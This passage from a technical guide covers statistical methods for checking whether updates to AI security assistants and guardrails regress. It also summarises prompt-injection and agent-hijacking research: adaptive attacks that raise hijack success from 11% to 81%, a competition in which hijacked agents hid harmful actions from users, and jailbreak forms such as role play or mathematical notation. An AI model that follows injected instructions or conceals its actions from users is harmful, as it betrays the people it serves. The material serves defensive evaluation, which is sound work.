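Finding the largest such region is too difficult, so the method searches among simple shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives each weight its own permitted range. The company trains on the new attacks as usual, then moves any weights outside the region to the nearest point inside it. If a weight's range is 0.45 to 0.60 and training sets it to 0.70, the company changes it to 0.60. The limit holds whatever the new training data contain, because it depends only on the final weights.

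A filter's average error rate could stay below δ while the filter gets much worse at detecting fake invoices. The method can handle several tasks by computing a region for each and keeping the weights where all the regions overlap. A company could treat each important slice, such as fake invoices, as a task with its own limit on missed attacks.

The guarantee has a small probability of failing, because the company estimates the error from a limited number of examples. It also covers only attacks like those in the old data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as recognising images and classifying hate speech, so a company would have to test whether it works for phishing. The more slices the company protects, the smaller the overlap may become, which may leave the filter too little room to learn the new attacks. In that case the company can accept a higher error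 rate on some old attacks, or train a second filter for the new ones and leave the first unchanged.

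## Separating real regressions from chance and grading error

When the example company compared its two versions on 500 attacks, version B missed 12 that version A had caught and caught 17 that version A had missed. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Others may be mistakes by the grader, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as correct.

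### Why the same system gives different results

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it will occasionally close an alert that it flags nine times out of ten. Output still varies at a temperature of zero, although *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes it as deterministic. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, attributes the remaining variation to the few cases where two options are almost tied.

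In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on 25,282 benchmark questions. They ran a small Llama model twice with the same command. It scored 42.43% and 42.45%, but 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing only the graphics chips or the software that ran the model, which in theory makes no difference, flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of answers. At these rates, a suite of 500 attacks would have between 7 and 14 flips without any real change. A model that already catches 95% of the attacks would probably have fewer flips, because fewer cases would be borderline.

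Agents can vary more, since a different early search can lead to a different investigation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores varied over ten runs each, even at temperature zero. It warns that a gain of three percentage points in a single run could be pure chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the variation between single runs at 2.2 to 6.0 points, based on 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. Results for Amazon's security agent on SIR-Bench also varied, with standard deviations of one to three points over ten runs, according to Begimher and colleagues.

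This variation is easy to mistake for an effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed agents that run after the ranking and therefore can't affect it. The ranking score still changed by up to 2.4 points on 624 patients, and a reader who took this at face value would have concluded that one of the agents was harmful. A security team could make the same mistake by editing a prompt, running its suite once and crediting the edit with a two-point gain. To measure its own variation, the company can run version A twice while it is still available and count the flips.

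### More runs or more cases

Running each case several times reduces this noise, but it reveals nothing about attacks that aren't in the suite. If a suite has n independent cases and the company runs each one k times, the uncertainty in the average score has two parts:

Variance of the score = (variance between cases) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × k)

More runs reduce only the error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose an assistant always catches 80% of attacks and catches the other 20% half the time, so its true recall is 90%. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured recall.

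| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, once each | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 attacks, ten times each | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 attacks, once each | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Even with unlimited runs of the same 100 attacks, the standard error would stay at 2.0 points, because those 100 might be easier or harder than the attacks the company faces.

Similar cases also don't count as fully separate evidence. SIR-Bench's 794 cases come from only 129 incident patterns, about six per pattern, and an agent that fails on one version of a pattern may fail on the others. If results within a pattern have a correlation of 0.5, the 794 cases provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. One way to account for this is to resample whole groups instead of single cases when estimating uncertainty. Huo, Wan and colleagues did this in *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026)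 when testing video models, because each computer-generated scene produced two test cases.

Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether a particular flip is real. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, planned three runs of each condition in their guardrail test and based their comparisons on the majority result for each case, so three runs of one attack count as one attack.

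### The exact McNemar test

If the two versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would split the flips at least as unevenly as in the actual results. The company has 29 flips, 12 of them losses, so:

p = 2 × (probability of 12 or fewer heads in 29 tosses) = 2 × 0.229 ≈ 0.46

Two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven almost half the time, so the suite provides no real evidence that version B's overall recall is better or worse. The factor of two covers uneven splits in either direction. The calculation ignores the 471 attacks on which the versions agree, because they can't show which version is better.

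Treating the two recall figures as if they came from separate sets of attacks is a common mistake. It overstates the uncertainty, because both versions catch and miss many of the same attacks. Kübler and colleagues estimate that in typical comparisons of compressed models, this mistake would more than double the apparent error and hide real losses.

The result is different for credential theft, where version B had 12 losses and no gains. The probability of 12 fair coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)^12, or about 0.0005. But the company found this slice by looking through 20. If it tests 20 unchanged slices at the usual 5% threshold, it has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. That gives about 0.01, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. The number of tests has to include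 every slice the company examined, including any it defined after seeing the results.

Kübler and colleagues use another test for damage in one area. They find the task with the most significant drop, then simulate coin tosses for all the tasks to see how often chance alone would produce a drop that significant in any of them. For one compressed Llama model, whose overall score had fallen by only 0.11 points, this test gave a p-value of 0.014, while a test of all the questions together gave 0.21.

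They also suggest a way to run such tests with fewer questions. They ran a model ten times with some added randomness and found that nearly half of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark never flipped. The remaining questions still showed most of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. A security team should be careful with this shortcut, because an update can break previously stable cases. Version A might have caught all 12 of the lost credential theft attacks every time, in which case the shortened test would have left them out.

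### Why finding no significant loss is not enough

A p-value of 0.46 doesn't show that version B is safe. With 500 attacks and about 29 flips, a true one-point loss of recall would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time. At the same flip rate, the company would need about 4,500 attacks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Khan and colleagues tested a set of safeguards, made up of prompts and filters, on 150 items with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The share of attack prompts that led to unsafe behaviour rose from 8.0% without the safeguards to 13.3% with them. The safeguards fixed 4 cases and broke 10 (p = 0.18). A company that accepted any change without a statistically significant loss would have accepted this one, even though harmful responses increased on every benchmark of harmful requests.

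A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the company sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss in performance it will accept. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that margin and accepts the update only if the results contradict this. The lower end of the confidence interval for the difference in performance (new minus old) must therefore be above the negative of the margin.

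For the 500 attacks:

- Difference in recall = (17 − 12) / 500 = +1.0 point
- Standard error = √(12 + 17 − (17 − 12)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 1.08 points
- 95% interval = 1.0 ± 1.96 × 1.08, or about −1.1 to +3.1 points

Version B passes with a margin of two points, because the interval excludes a loss that large. It fails with a margin of one point because 500 attacks are too few to rule out a loss of more than one point, though the true loss may be smaller.

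Whether an update passes also depends on the confidence level. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If the company instead allowed a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a bad update, the lower limit would be about −0.8 and version B would pass with a margin of one point. The company therefore has to set both the margin and the confidence level before it sees the results. "Deciding whether to accept an update" explains how to choose the margin.

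In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated several acceptance rules with 512 cases per slice. In each simulated update, one slice lost slightly more than allowed and every other slice improved. The table shows how often each rule wrongly accepted the update.

| Rule for accepting an update | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
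|---|---|---|---|
| The measured loss is within the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No slice has a significant loss beyond the margin | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The harmful slice was only just over the limit, so these cases were hard by design. The rule based on significant losses gets worse with more slices because the correction for multiple tests makes it harder to detect harm in any one slice. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction because a bad update has at least one bad slice and must pass the test for that slice to be accepted, which happens at most 5% of the time.

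Version B would fail this rule because its recall on credential theft fell by 30 points. But a good update may also fail, because it has to pass every test. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there were too few test cases to show that the new one was safe.

Reusing the same test cases can also make the procedure unreliable. Suppose the company tries 100 prompts with version B and accepts any that passes. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, this approach accepted at least one 97.5% of the time. The company should choose its prompt using one set of cases and run the final test on another.

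### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the company makes 300 independent attempts to hijack the assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%, because the chance of all 300 failing at that rate is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of about 3/n after n attempts without a success. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

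By the same rule, small slices can't support strict margins. If version B loses none of the 40 attacks in a slice, its true loss rate could still be as high as 7%. Ruling out a loss of more than two percentage points would take about 150 attacks with no losses.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks, so 300 rewordings of the same attack are much weaker evidence. It also assumes that the grader catches every success. If the grader catches only 20% of successful attacks, zero detected successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI graders of customer transactions, concludes that a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked the grader independently.

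### Testing release after release

Anthropic has recently released a model about every three weeks, or about 17 a year. A company that tests each one for performance losses at the 5% significance level has about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if none of the releases is worse. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) includes a method that spreads a fixed error budget over successive updates. A budget of 5% a year would give each of the 17 tests a threshold of about 0.3%. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real losses harder to detect, so the company needs more test cases.

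Ordinary tests also assume that the company decides in advance how many cases to run. If it checks the results after every 50 cases and stops once they look good, each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real result. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) argues that guarantees about updates should hold even when the operator monitors the results continuously and stops at any time.

Performance can decline gradually over many successive updates even if each one passes its test. *BRIDGE* (2026) calls this "bio-creep", a term from medical device regulation. With a two-point margin, five updates that each lower recall by 1.5 points could all pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points. To prevent this, the company can compare every new version with its stored results for version A as well as with the version it currently uses.

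Between releases, the company also reruns its suite on the same pinned version to look for silent changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits this because it adds up small deviations that would look harmless in any single week:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + misses this week − usual misses − allowance)

Suppose version A usually misses 25 of the 500 attacks, with a standard deviation of two misses between runs. The company wants to detect an increase of two misses, so it sets the allowance to one, half that increase, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds eight.

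| Week | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 3 |
| 5 | 27 | 4 |
| 6 | 29 | 7 |
| 7 | 28 | 9 (alarm) |

If the weekly misses roughly follow a normal distribution, this chart raises a false alarm about once every six years and takes about eight weeks to detect a lasting increase of two misses a week. A rule that considered each week separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 weeks. A sudden large loss, such as 35 misses in one week, would set off the chart's alarm immediately.

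### When the grader changes

A simple rule can grade triage verdicts, because the assistant either flags an alert or closes it. It is harder to judge an investigation report or decide whether an agent obeyed a hidden instruction, and companies often use another language model for this. If the provider updates that model, scores can change even if the system under test has not.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) measured how such updates affect AI graders of search results. The graders rated how relevant a passage was to a query from 0 to 3. The researchers changed only the model, not the prompts, and compared the ratings with human ones. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for a rating directly. The other, EXAM, has the model judge how well the passage answers a list of questions and derives the rating from those judgments.

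When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, the regression rate was 28.0% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. These figures must be shares of all ratings. Yu and colleagues describe 28.0% as a share of the ratings that the older model got right, but a loss of that size could not have lowered exact agreement with the human ratings by about 21 points, as happened with UMBRELA. Of the ratings that the older model got right, the newer model therefore got about half wrong with UMBRELA and about a quarter wrong with EXAM.

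Despite those losses, the newer model graded better than the old one with EXAM. Its exact agreement on the 2019 dataset rose from 39.0% to 45.1%, while with UMBRELA it fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. Some other updates caused much smaller changes, such as the one from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which had a regression rate of 2.3% with UMBRELA. Run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain the larger changes, since three repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models varied by less than 0.1 points. However, the researchers didn't repeat the GPT runs.

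Rating search results isn't a security task, and a rating that is off by one point counts as wrong here, so a grader that only decides whether an attack succeeded may be more stable. Still, a company can't assume that a newer model will grade better with the existing prompt.

The rest of the grading software can also cause errors. Huo and colleagues found a bug in their own scoring code. Fixing it raised accuracy by 0.2 points but changed the results of 11 of their 506 tests. Another revision raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 results, although correct verdicts fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because more tests ended in ties, which the accuracy calculation excludes.

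### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can correct the score. For a grader of attacks, sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures. Suppose the true attack success rate is t. The grader reports a success either when it recognises a successful attack or when it mistakes a failed one for a success, so:

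Reported rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

t = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports an attack success rate of 10%, the implied true rate is therefore (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 5.9%. The table shows the effect of regrading the same 1,000 attacks, 59 of which succeeded, with a better grader.

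| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% |
| Successful attacks marked as successes, of 59 | 53 | 56 |
| Failed attacks marked as successes, of 941 | 47 | 19 |
| Reported attack success rate | 10.0% | 7.5% |

The reported rate falls by a quarter, although the system is the same. If the company had switched graders and moved from version A to version B at the same time, it might have credited version B with the drop. Both reported rates are too high because most attacks fail, and misgrading even a small share of the failed ones produces many false successes.

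The company has to estimate the error rates from a check set of outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the company labels 100 successful and 100 failed attacks, and the old grader gets 90 of the successful ones and 95 of the failed ones right, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0% to about 10%. The company then can't tell whether any of the 1,000 attacks succeeded. Labelling 1,000 failed attacks instead, with the same error rates, narrows the interval to between 3.3% and 8.8%. Extra labels for successful attacks would help much less here, because most of the grader's mistakes involve failed ones. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample of each kind and using the results to decide how to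 divide the remaining labels.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can make the comparison worse when this isn't true. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One AI grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. The grader was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so any error in the assumed rates has a much larger effect when that number is small. In the company's example the number is 0.85, so the danger is much smaller.

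A grader's error rate could easily differ between two versions of a security assistant. Suppose version A ignores hidden instructions without comment, while version B reports finding them and not following them. A careless grader might count that report as a successful attack. Khan and colleagues found this problem in their own tests, where most of the "successful" attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex in one round were summaries that merely mentioned the hidden text. They changed the grading rules and regraded every condition under them in the next round, because results from before and after the change weren't comparable.

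The safest approach is to label outputs from both versions and estimate the grader's error rates separately for each. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts with the human labels for each model and uses the grader only to adjust them. Suppose analysts find that 6% of attacks succeeded in a labelled sample of version B's outputs. The grader reports 10% for that sample and 11% for all the outputs, so the estimate rises from 6% to at most 7%. If the grader is poor, PPI++ makes a smaller adjustment and relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When a grader is that unreliable, Fiedler advises making weaker claims instead of looking for a better formula.

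### Keeping the grader stable

Researchers disagree on how to judge whether an attack has succeeded, according to *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), and some benchmarks fix a single grader to keep their results comparable. A company can do the same by pinning the grader's model and keeping its prompt, settings and scoring code unchanged while it compares two versions of its AI system. A fixed grader still makes mistakes, and it can make different mistakes on each version, but updates to the grader don't affect the comparison.

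Providers retire pinned models, so the company will eventually have to replace the grader. Before the old one disappears, the company should:

1. Run the new grader on the human-labelled check set and compare its sensitivity and specificity with the old grader's.
2. Use the new grader to regrade the stored outputs of every version it still wants to compare. This works even for versions that the provider has already retired.
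3. Read the cases on which the two graders disagree, since these may reveal an ambiguous rule or a bug.
4. Record which grader produced each score, and never compare an old grader's score for version A with a new grader's score for version B.

A simple rule can replace an AI grader only if its grades match people's. Khan and colleagues compared their AI grader with a program that looked for refusals at the start of each response. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.22 in the first round and 0.05 in the second, partly because the program missed refusals that the model phrased as suggestions to do something else. By contrast, Begimher and colleagues first tried a language model for matching findings in SIR-Bench, but people often disagreed with its decisions, so they chose a simple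 text comparison.

Human labels aren't perfect either. The security engineers who labelled SIR-Bench agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The company should similarly have two analysts independently label each output in the check set, without knowing which version produced it.

Analysts don't have to label every alert to compare two versions of a model. If both versions flag an alert, they are either both right or both wrong, so a label can't change the difference between their accuracy. *BRIDGE* describes a method that therefore requests labels only for the items on which two versions differ. If the company runs both versions on 10,000 alerts and they disagree on 150, analysts can find out which version is more accurate by labelling just those 150. Those labels don't reveal how many intrusions both versions missed, so the company can't use them to measure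 recall.

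## When attacks change and the tests do not

Suppose the example company keeps version A, pins its grader and finds every week that the assistant still catches 95% of the 500 attacks in the test suite. If intruders have since changed their methods, the weekly result will still be 95% because the test uses the same 500 attacks, but the assistant may catch far fewer of the attacks that now reach it.

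An evaluation is stale when its score no longer predicts the real-world performance it is meant to indicate. This happens either because the threat has changed or because the models or the test itself have changed, for example when a new model has already seen the answers. "How test suites wear out and how to renew them" covers the second cause.

Even a modest shift in attackers' methods can lower the assistant's recall. If 20% of real intrusions use a method that the suite lacks, and the assistant catches 40% of those and 95% of the rest, its true recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. Of the 20 intrusions a day, it misses about three instead of one. Monitoring for silent model changes doesn't detect this drop, because the model hasn't changed.

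### Testing in order of time

Malware researchers have studied this problem for years. They often test a classifier by shuffling a collection of labelled apps, training on 80% of them and testing on the rest. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) concluded that flaws in experiments commonly inflated the published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers, which had reached 0.99.

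One flaw in such tests is that they split samples into training and test sets at random, ignoring when each sample appeared. Malware comes in families of similar variants released over time. Suppose a family appears in March and has 50 variants by December. A random 80/20 split puts about 40 of them in the training set and ten in the test set, so the classifier may recognise a variant from March because it was trained on later ones. A filter that a company installed in February would have had to detect the family without training on any of its variants.

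Pendlebury and colleagues call this temporal bias. They also describe spatial bias, in which the ratio of malware to harmless apps differs from real use, which is the base-rate problem again. Their framework sets rules against both, and they used it to test three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

In a time-ordered test, every training example is older than every test example. The harmless and malicious examples should also come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising the year an app was written, without learning anything about malware.

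The tester then calculates the score for each month after training. A metric called area under time (AUT) condenses these scores into one number. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods, then:

AUT = [f(1)/2 + f(2) + … + f(N − 1) + f(N)/2] / (N − 1)

This is the average height of the line that joins the monthly scores. Any score can go into the formula, including recall or F1. Suppose the company trains a phishing filter on emails up to December, and its recall then develops as follows:

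| January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 90% | 85% | 78% | 72% | 66% |

The AUT is (47 + 90 + 85 + 78 + 72 + 33) / 5, or 81%. A filter with a steady recall of 81% would have the same AUT but perform much better by June. The company should therefore keep the monthly figures, which it can also use to decide when to retrain. If it needs a recall of at least 80%, this filter meets that requirement for three months.

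The extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not perform consistently over time, even with retraining. It also lets testers choose the period that matters to them, such as the next three months, which suits a company that expects to replace the model within that time.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) applies time-ordered testing to detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The benchmark contains ten months of dated prompts, both harmless and malicious. One detector learned from human labels for the first month and from its own verdicts after that, and it did as well as a detector that had correct labels throughout. This is encouraging for a company that can't label every alert. However, a detector that learns from its own verdicts can train on its own mistakes, and an attacker who can send it traffic has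 a reason to cause those mistakes.

The example company doesn't train the model behind its triage assistant, but it can still record when each attack in its suite first appeared and report recall separately for old and new ones. If version A catches 97% of the attacks from 2025 and 85% of those from the last three months, the second figure is the better estimate of next month's recall. If there are only 40 recent attacks, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

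### Attacks aimed at one defence

The threat can also change because an attacker studies a particular defence and devises or adjusts an attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack. A fixed list of attacks tends to understate what such an attacker can achieve, because the list gives an average success rate and the attacker can pick the best method. Suppose a list has ten kinds of attack in equal numbers, and the assistant always resists nine of them but falls for the tenth 80% of the time. The attack success rate on the list is 8%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind and uses only that will succeed 80% of the time.

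Published lists also lose their force because developers know them, and can train a model or write a filter to stop exactly those attacks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured the gap in an early experiment. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent works with simulated tools for office work, travel, chat and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task but comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

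CAISI tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October 2024, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks against it using some of the office tasks, and tried them on others they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest known attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know the details of the agent's task.

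CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's goals separately. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, or 80% when attackers could try 25 times, but the rates differed widely between goals. Attackers often got the agent to run a malicious program. They succeeded less often at stealing and deleting a user's files, which would do great damage.

That model is now old, so 81% is not an estimate for a current one, but the lesson for updates still applies. If the example company collects attacks that work against version A and then tries them on version B, version B has an advantage, because the attacks exploit version A's weaknesses. For a fair comparison, the testers need equal time to develop attacks against each version.

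Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same gap in published research. They adapted attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so the results show that these defences can fail but not how much effort a typical criminal would need.

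### What a competition adds

Newer models are harder to hijack, but people still manage it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this from the user in its final answer. The attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

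These rates are not comparable with CAISI's 81%, which is the success rate of one carefully developed attack. The competition rates include every failed attempt by every participant, skilled or not. On the other hand, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

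The organisers published 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked against an Alibaba Qwen model. None worked against any of the closed models. A company that tested Claude Opus 4.5 with this list would therefore have measured an attack success rate of 0%, although participants in the same competition had hijacked it. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked against the more robust models often worked against weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks collected against a weak or old model are thus a poor test of a strong new one.

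Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

The example company can't recruit 464 attackers, but it can hire two testers for a few days. They should attack a copy of the whole system, including the guardrail and the permissions. The company should keep some alerts from the testers, then check whether their attacks also work on those. It should record the success rate and how many hours the testers needed for their first success. It can then add the successful attacks to the fixed suite to check whether an old weakness has returned, though the results are weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

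### A guardrail with six updates in two months

A company can try to update its defences as fast as threats change. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, does this for a guardrail it sells to customers such as banks. The guardrail is a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that labels each request or answer as harmful or harmless. Before April 2026, staff collected examples of each new threat, labelled them and retrained the model by hand, which allowed three or four additions a month.

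Sangfor looks for two kinds of failure. In one, a familiar harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. The company's security team learns of these from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and online forums. In the other, the request takes an ordinary form but its topic is new to the guardrail. Customers report many of these too. A bank, for example, might notice that the guardrail allows requests for help with gambling.

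Software also searches live traffic for new topics that nobody has reported:

1. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It calculates the average distance between the conversation and the ten most similar examples in the training data.
3. It keeps the conversation if that distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training examples.
4. It groups similar conversations and sends a group to the security team once it has at least 30 members.
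5. The team decides whether the group is a new threat, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

Without grouping, the threshold would produce too many cases. If traffic resembled the training data, about 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 100 of the example company's 10,000 daily alerts. But grouping also makes the method miss rare attacks, such as an intruder's single carefully written message, which will never form a group of 30.

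Once the team has confirmed a threat, which takes about two hours of staff time, several language models write around 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new topic, the models make the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones, so that the guardrail learns to block advice on betting systems but not a question about how banks detect illegal payments. Sangfor keeps every new example that the current guardrail got wrong or classified with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones. It then trains a fresh model on the examples from all the updates so far.

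The result of the training decides what happens next:

| F1 on the new threat | Largest fall in F1 on any earlier threat | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 5 points or less | Deploy |
| 95 or more | More than 5 points | Further training, then another check |
| 90 to 95 | Any | Further training, then another check |
| Below 90 | Any | New training examples |

If the automated process fails twice on a threat, people take over. Four of the six updates in the study took about 16 hours and the two that needed further training took 24, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Sangfor encountered 15 new threats in two months and resolved 14 of them with the automated process. The process failed on the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are also weak in such languages.

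Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats. The table shows F1 on a test set for each threat, rounded to whole numbers.

| Update and its threat | Original guardrail | Just before this update | Just after it | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| 2. False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| 3. Dangerous safety advice | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
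| 4. Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| 5. Requests framed as role play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| 6. Requests in mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

The original version scored 86 on Aegis, a public benchmark for guardrails, and the final version scored 88. Between the same two versions, the score on false territorial claims rose from 22 to 99. A customer who followed only Aegis would have seen a sound product improve slightly and missed the much larger change, because Aegis was never an adequate test for this threat.

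AdaptiveGuard, a competing system that retrains when inputs look unusual, scored only 19 on false territorial claims. The claims appear in ordinary sentences, so they never triggered its detector. A company that watches only for unusual input can miss a new threat in the same way.

### How far to trust the Sangfor results

Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which built the main test sets. These sets consist largely of requests the guardrail got wrong in live traffic, both harmful ones it let through and harmless ones it flagged. The original scores therefore make the guardrail look worse on these threats than it was on average, so the gain appears larger.

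The F1 scores also depend on the share of harmful cases in the test set. In the gambling test, where nearly half the cases were harmful, the updated guardrail caught 98.9% of the harmful cases and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. If only 0.2% of real requests were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12% and an F1 of 21 instead of 99. The false positive rate on real requests could be much lower, because the harmless test cases were unusually difficult.

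As a more independent check, Ming and colleagues used attacks based on three published studies. These sets contain no harmless cases, so precision is always 100% and F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall). On one set of requests in mathematical notation, an F1 score of 92 corresponds to a recall of only 86%. The guardrail therefore missed 14% of those attacks, compared with 44% for the original version.

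Sangfor's deployment rule doesn't account for random variation in results. It also compares each version only with the one before, so small losses on an earlier threat could add up over several updates. The table shows this didn't happen here.

The guardrail checks only one request at a time, with or without its answer, so it would not recognise an attack that builds up over a conversation. The threats in the study also have little to do with intrusion detection. They come from Sangfor's content rules for the Chinese market, and a company elsewhere may have no interest in blocking false claims about territory. The study is good evidence that a security company can retrain a guardrail within a day, but weaker evidence of how well such a guardrail would stop instructions hidden in an alert.

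The 16 to 24 hours begin when the security team confirms a threat, not when the first attack arrives. If nobody notices an attack for three weeks, faster retraining shortens the company's exposure from about 24 days to 22. The frequent additions also create a difficulty for customers. Fourteen additions in two months is about one every four days, so the system configuration of a company that buys such a guardrail changes far more often than its language model does.

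### Whether any set of guardrails can be complete

Sangfor's process has no natural end, and one researcher argues that no such process can have one. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, offers a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every possible prompt. The proof adapts work by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. It runs as follows:

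1. A policy divides all possible prompts into acceptable and prohibited ones, and guardrails are computer programs that enforce it.
2. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because adding harmless text to one of them gives a longer one.
3. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.
4. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many prohibited prompts.
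5. Now imagine a program that goes through the prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt. The program is short. It has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂(n) bits to write. If n is a million, that is 20 bits.
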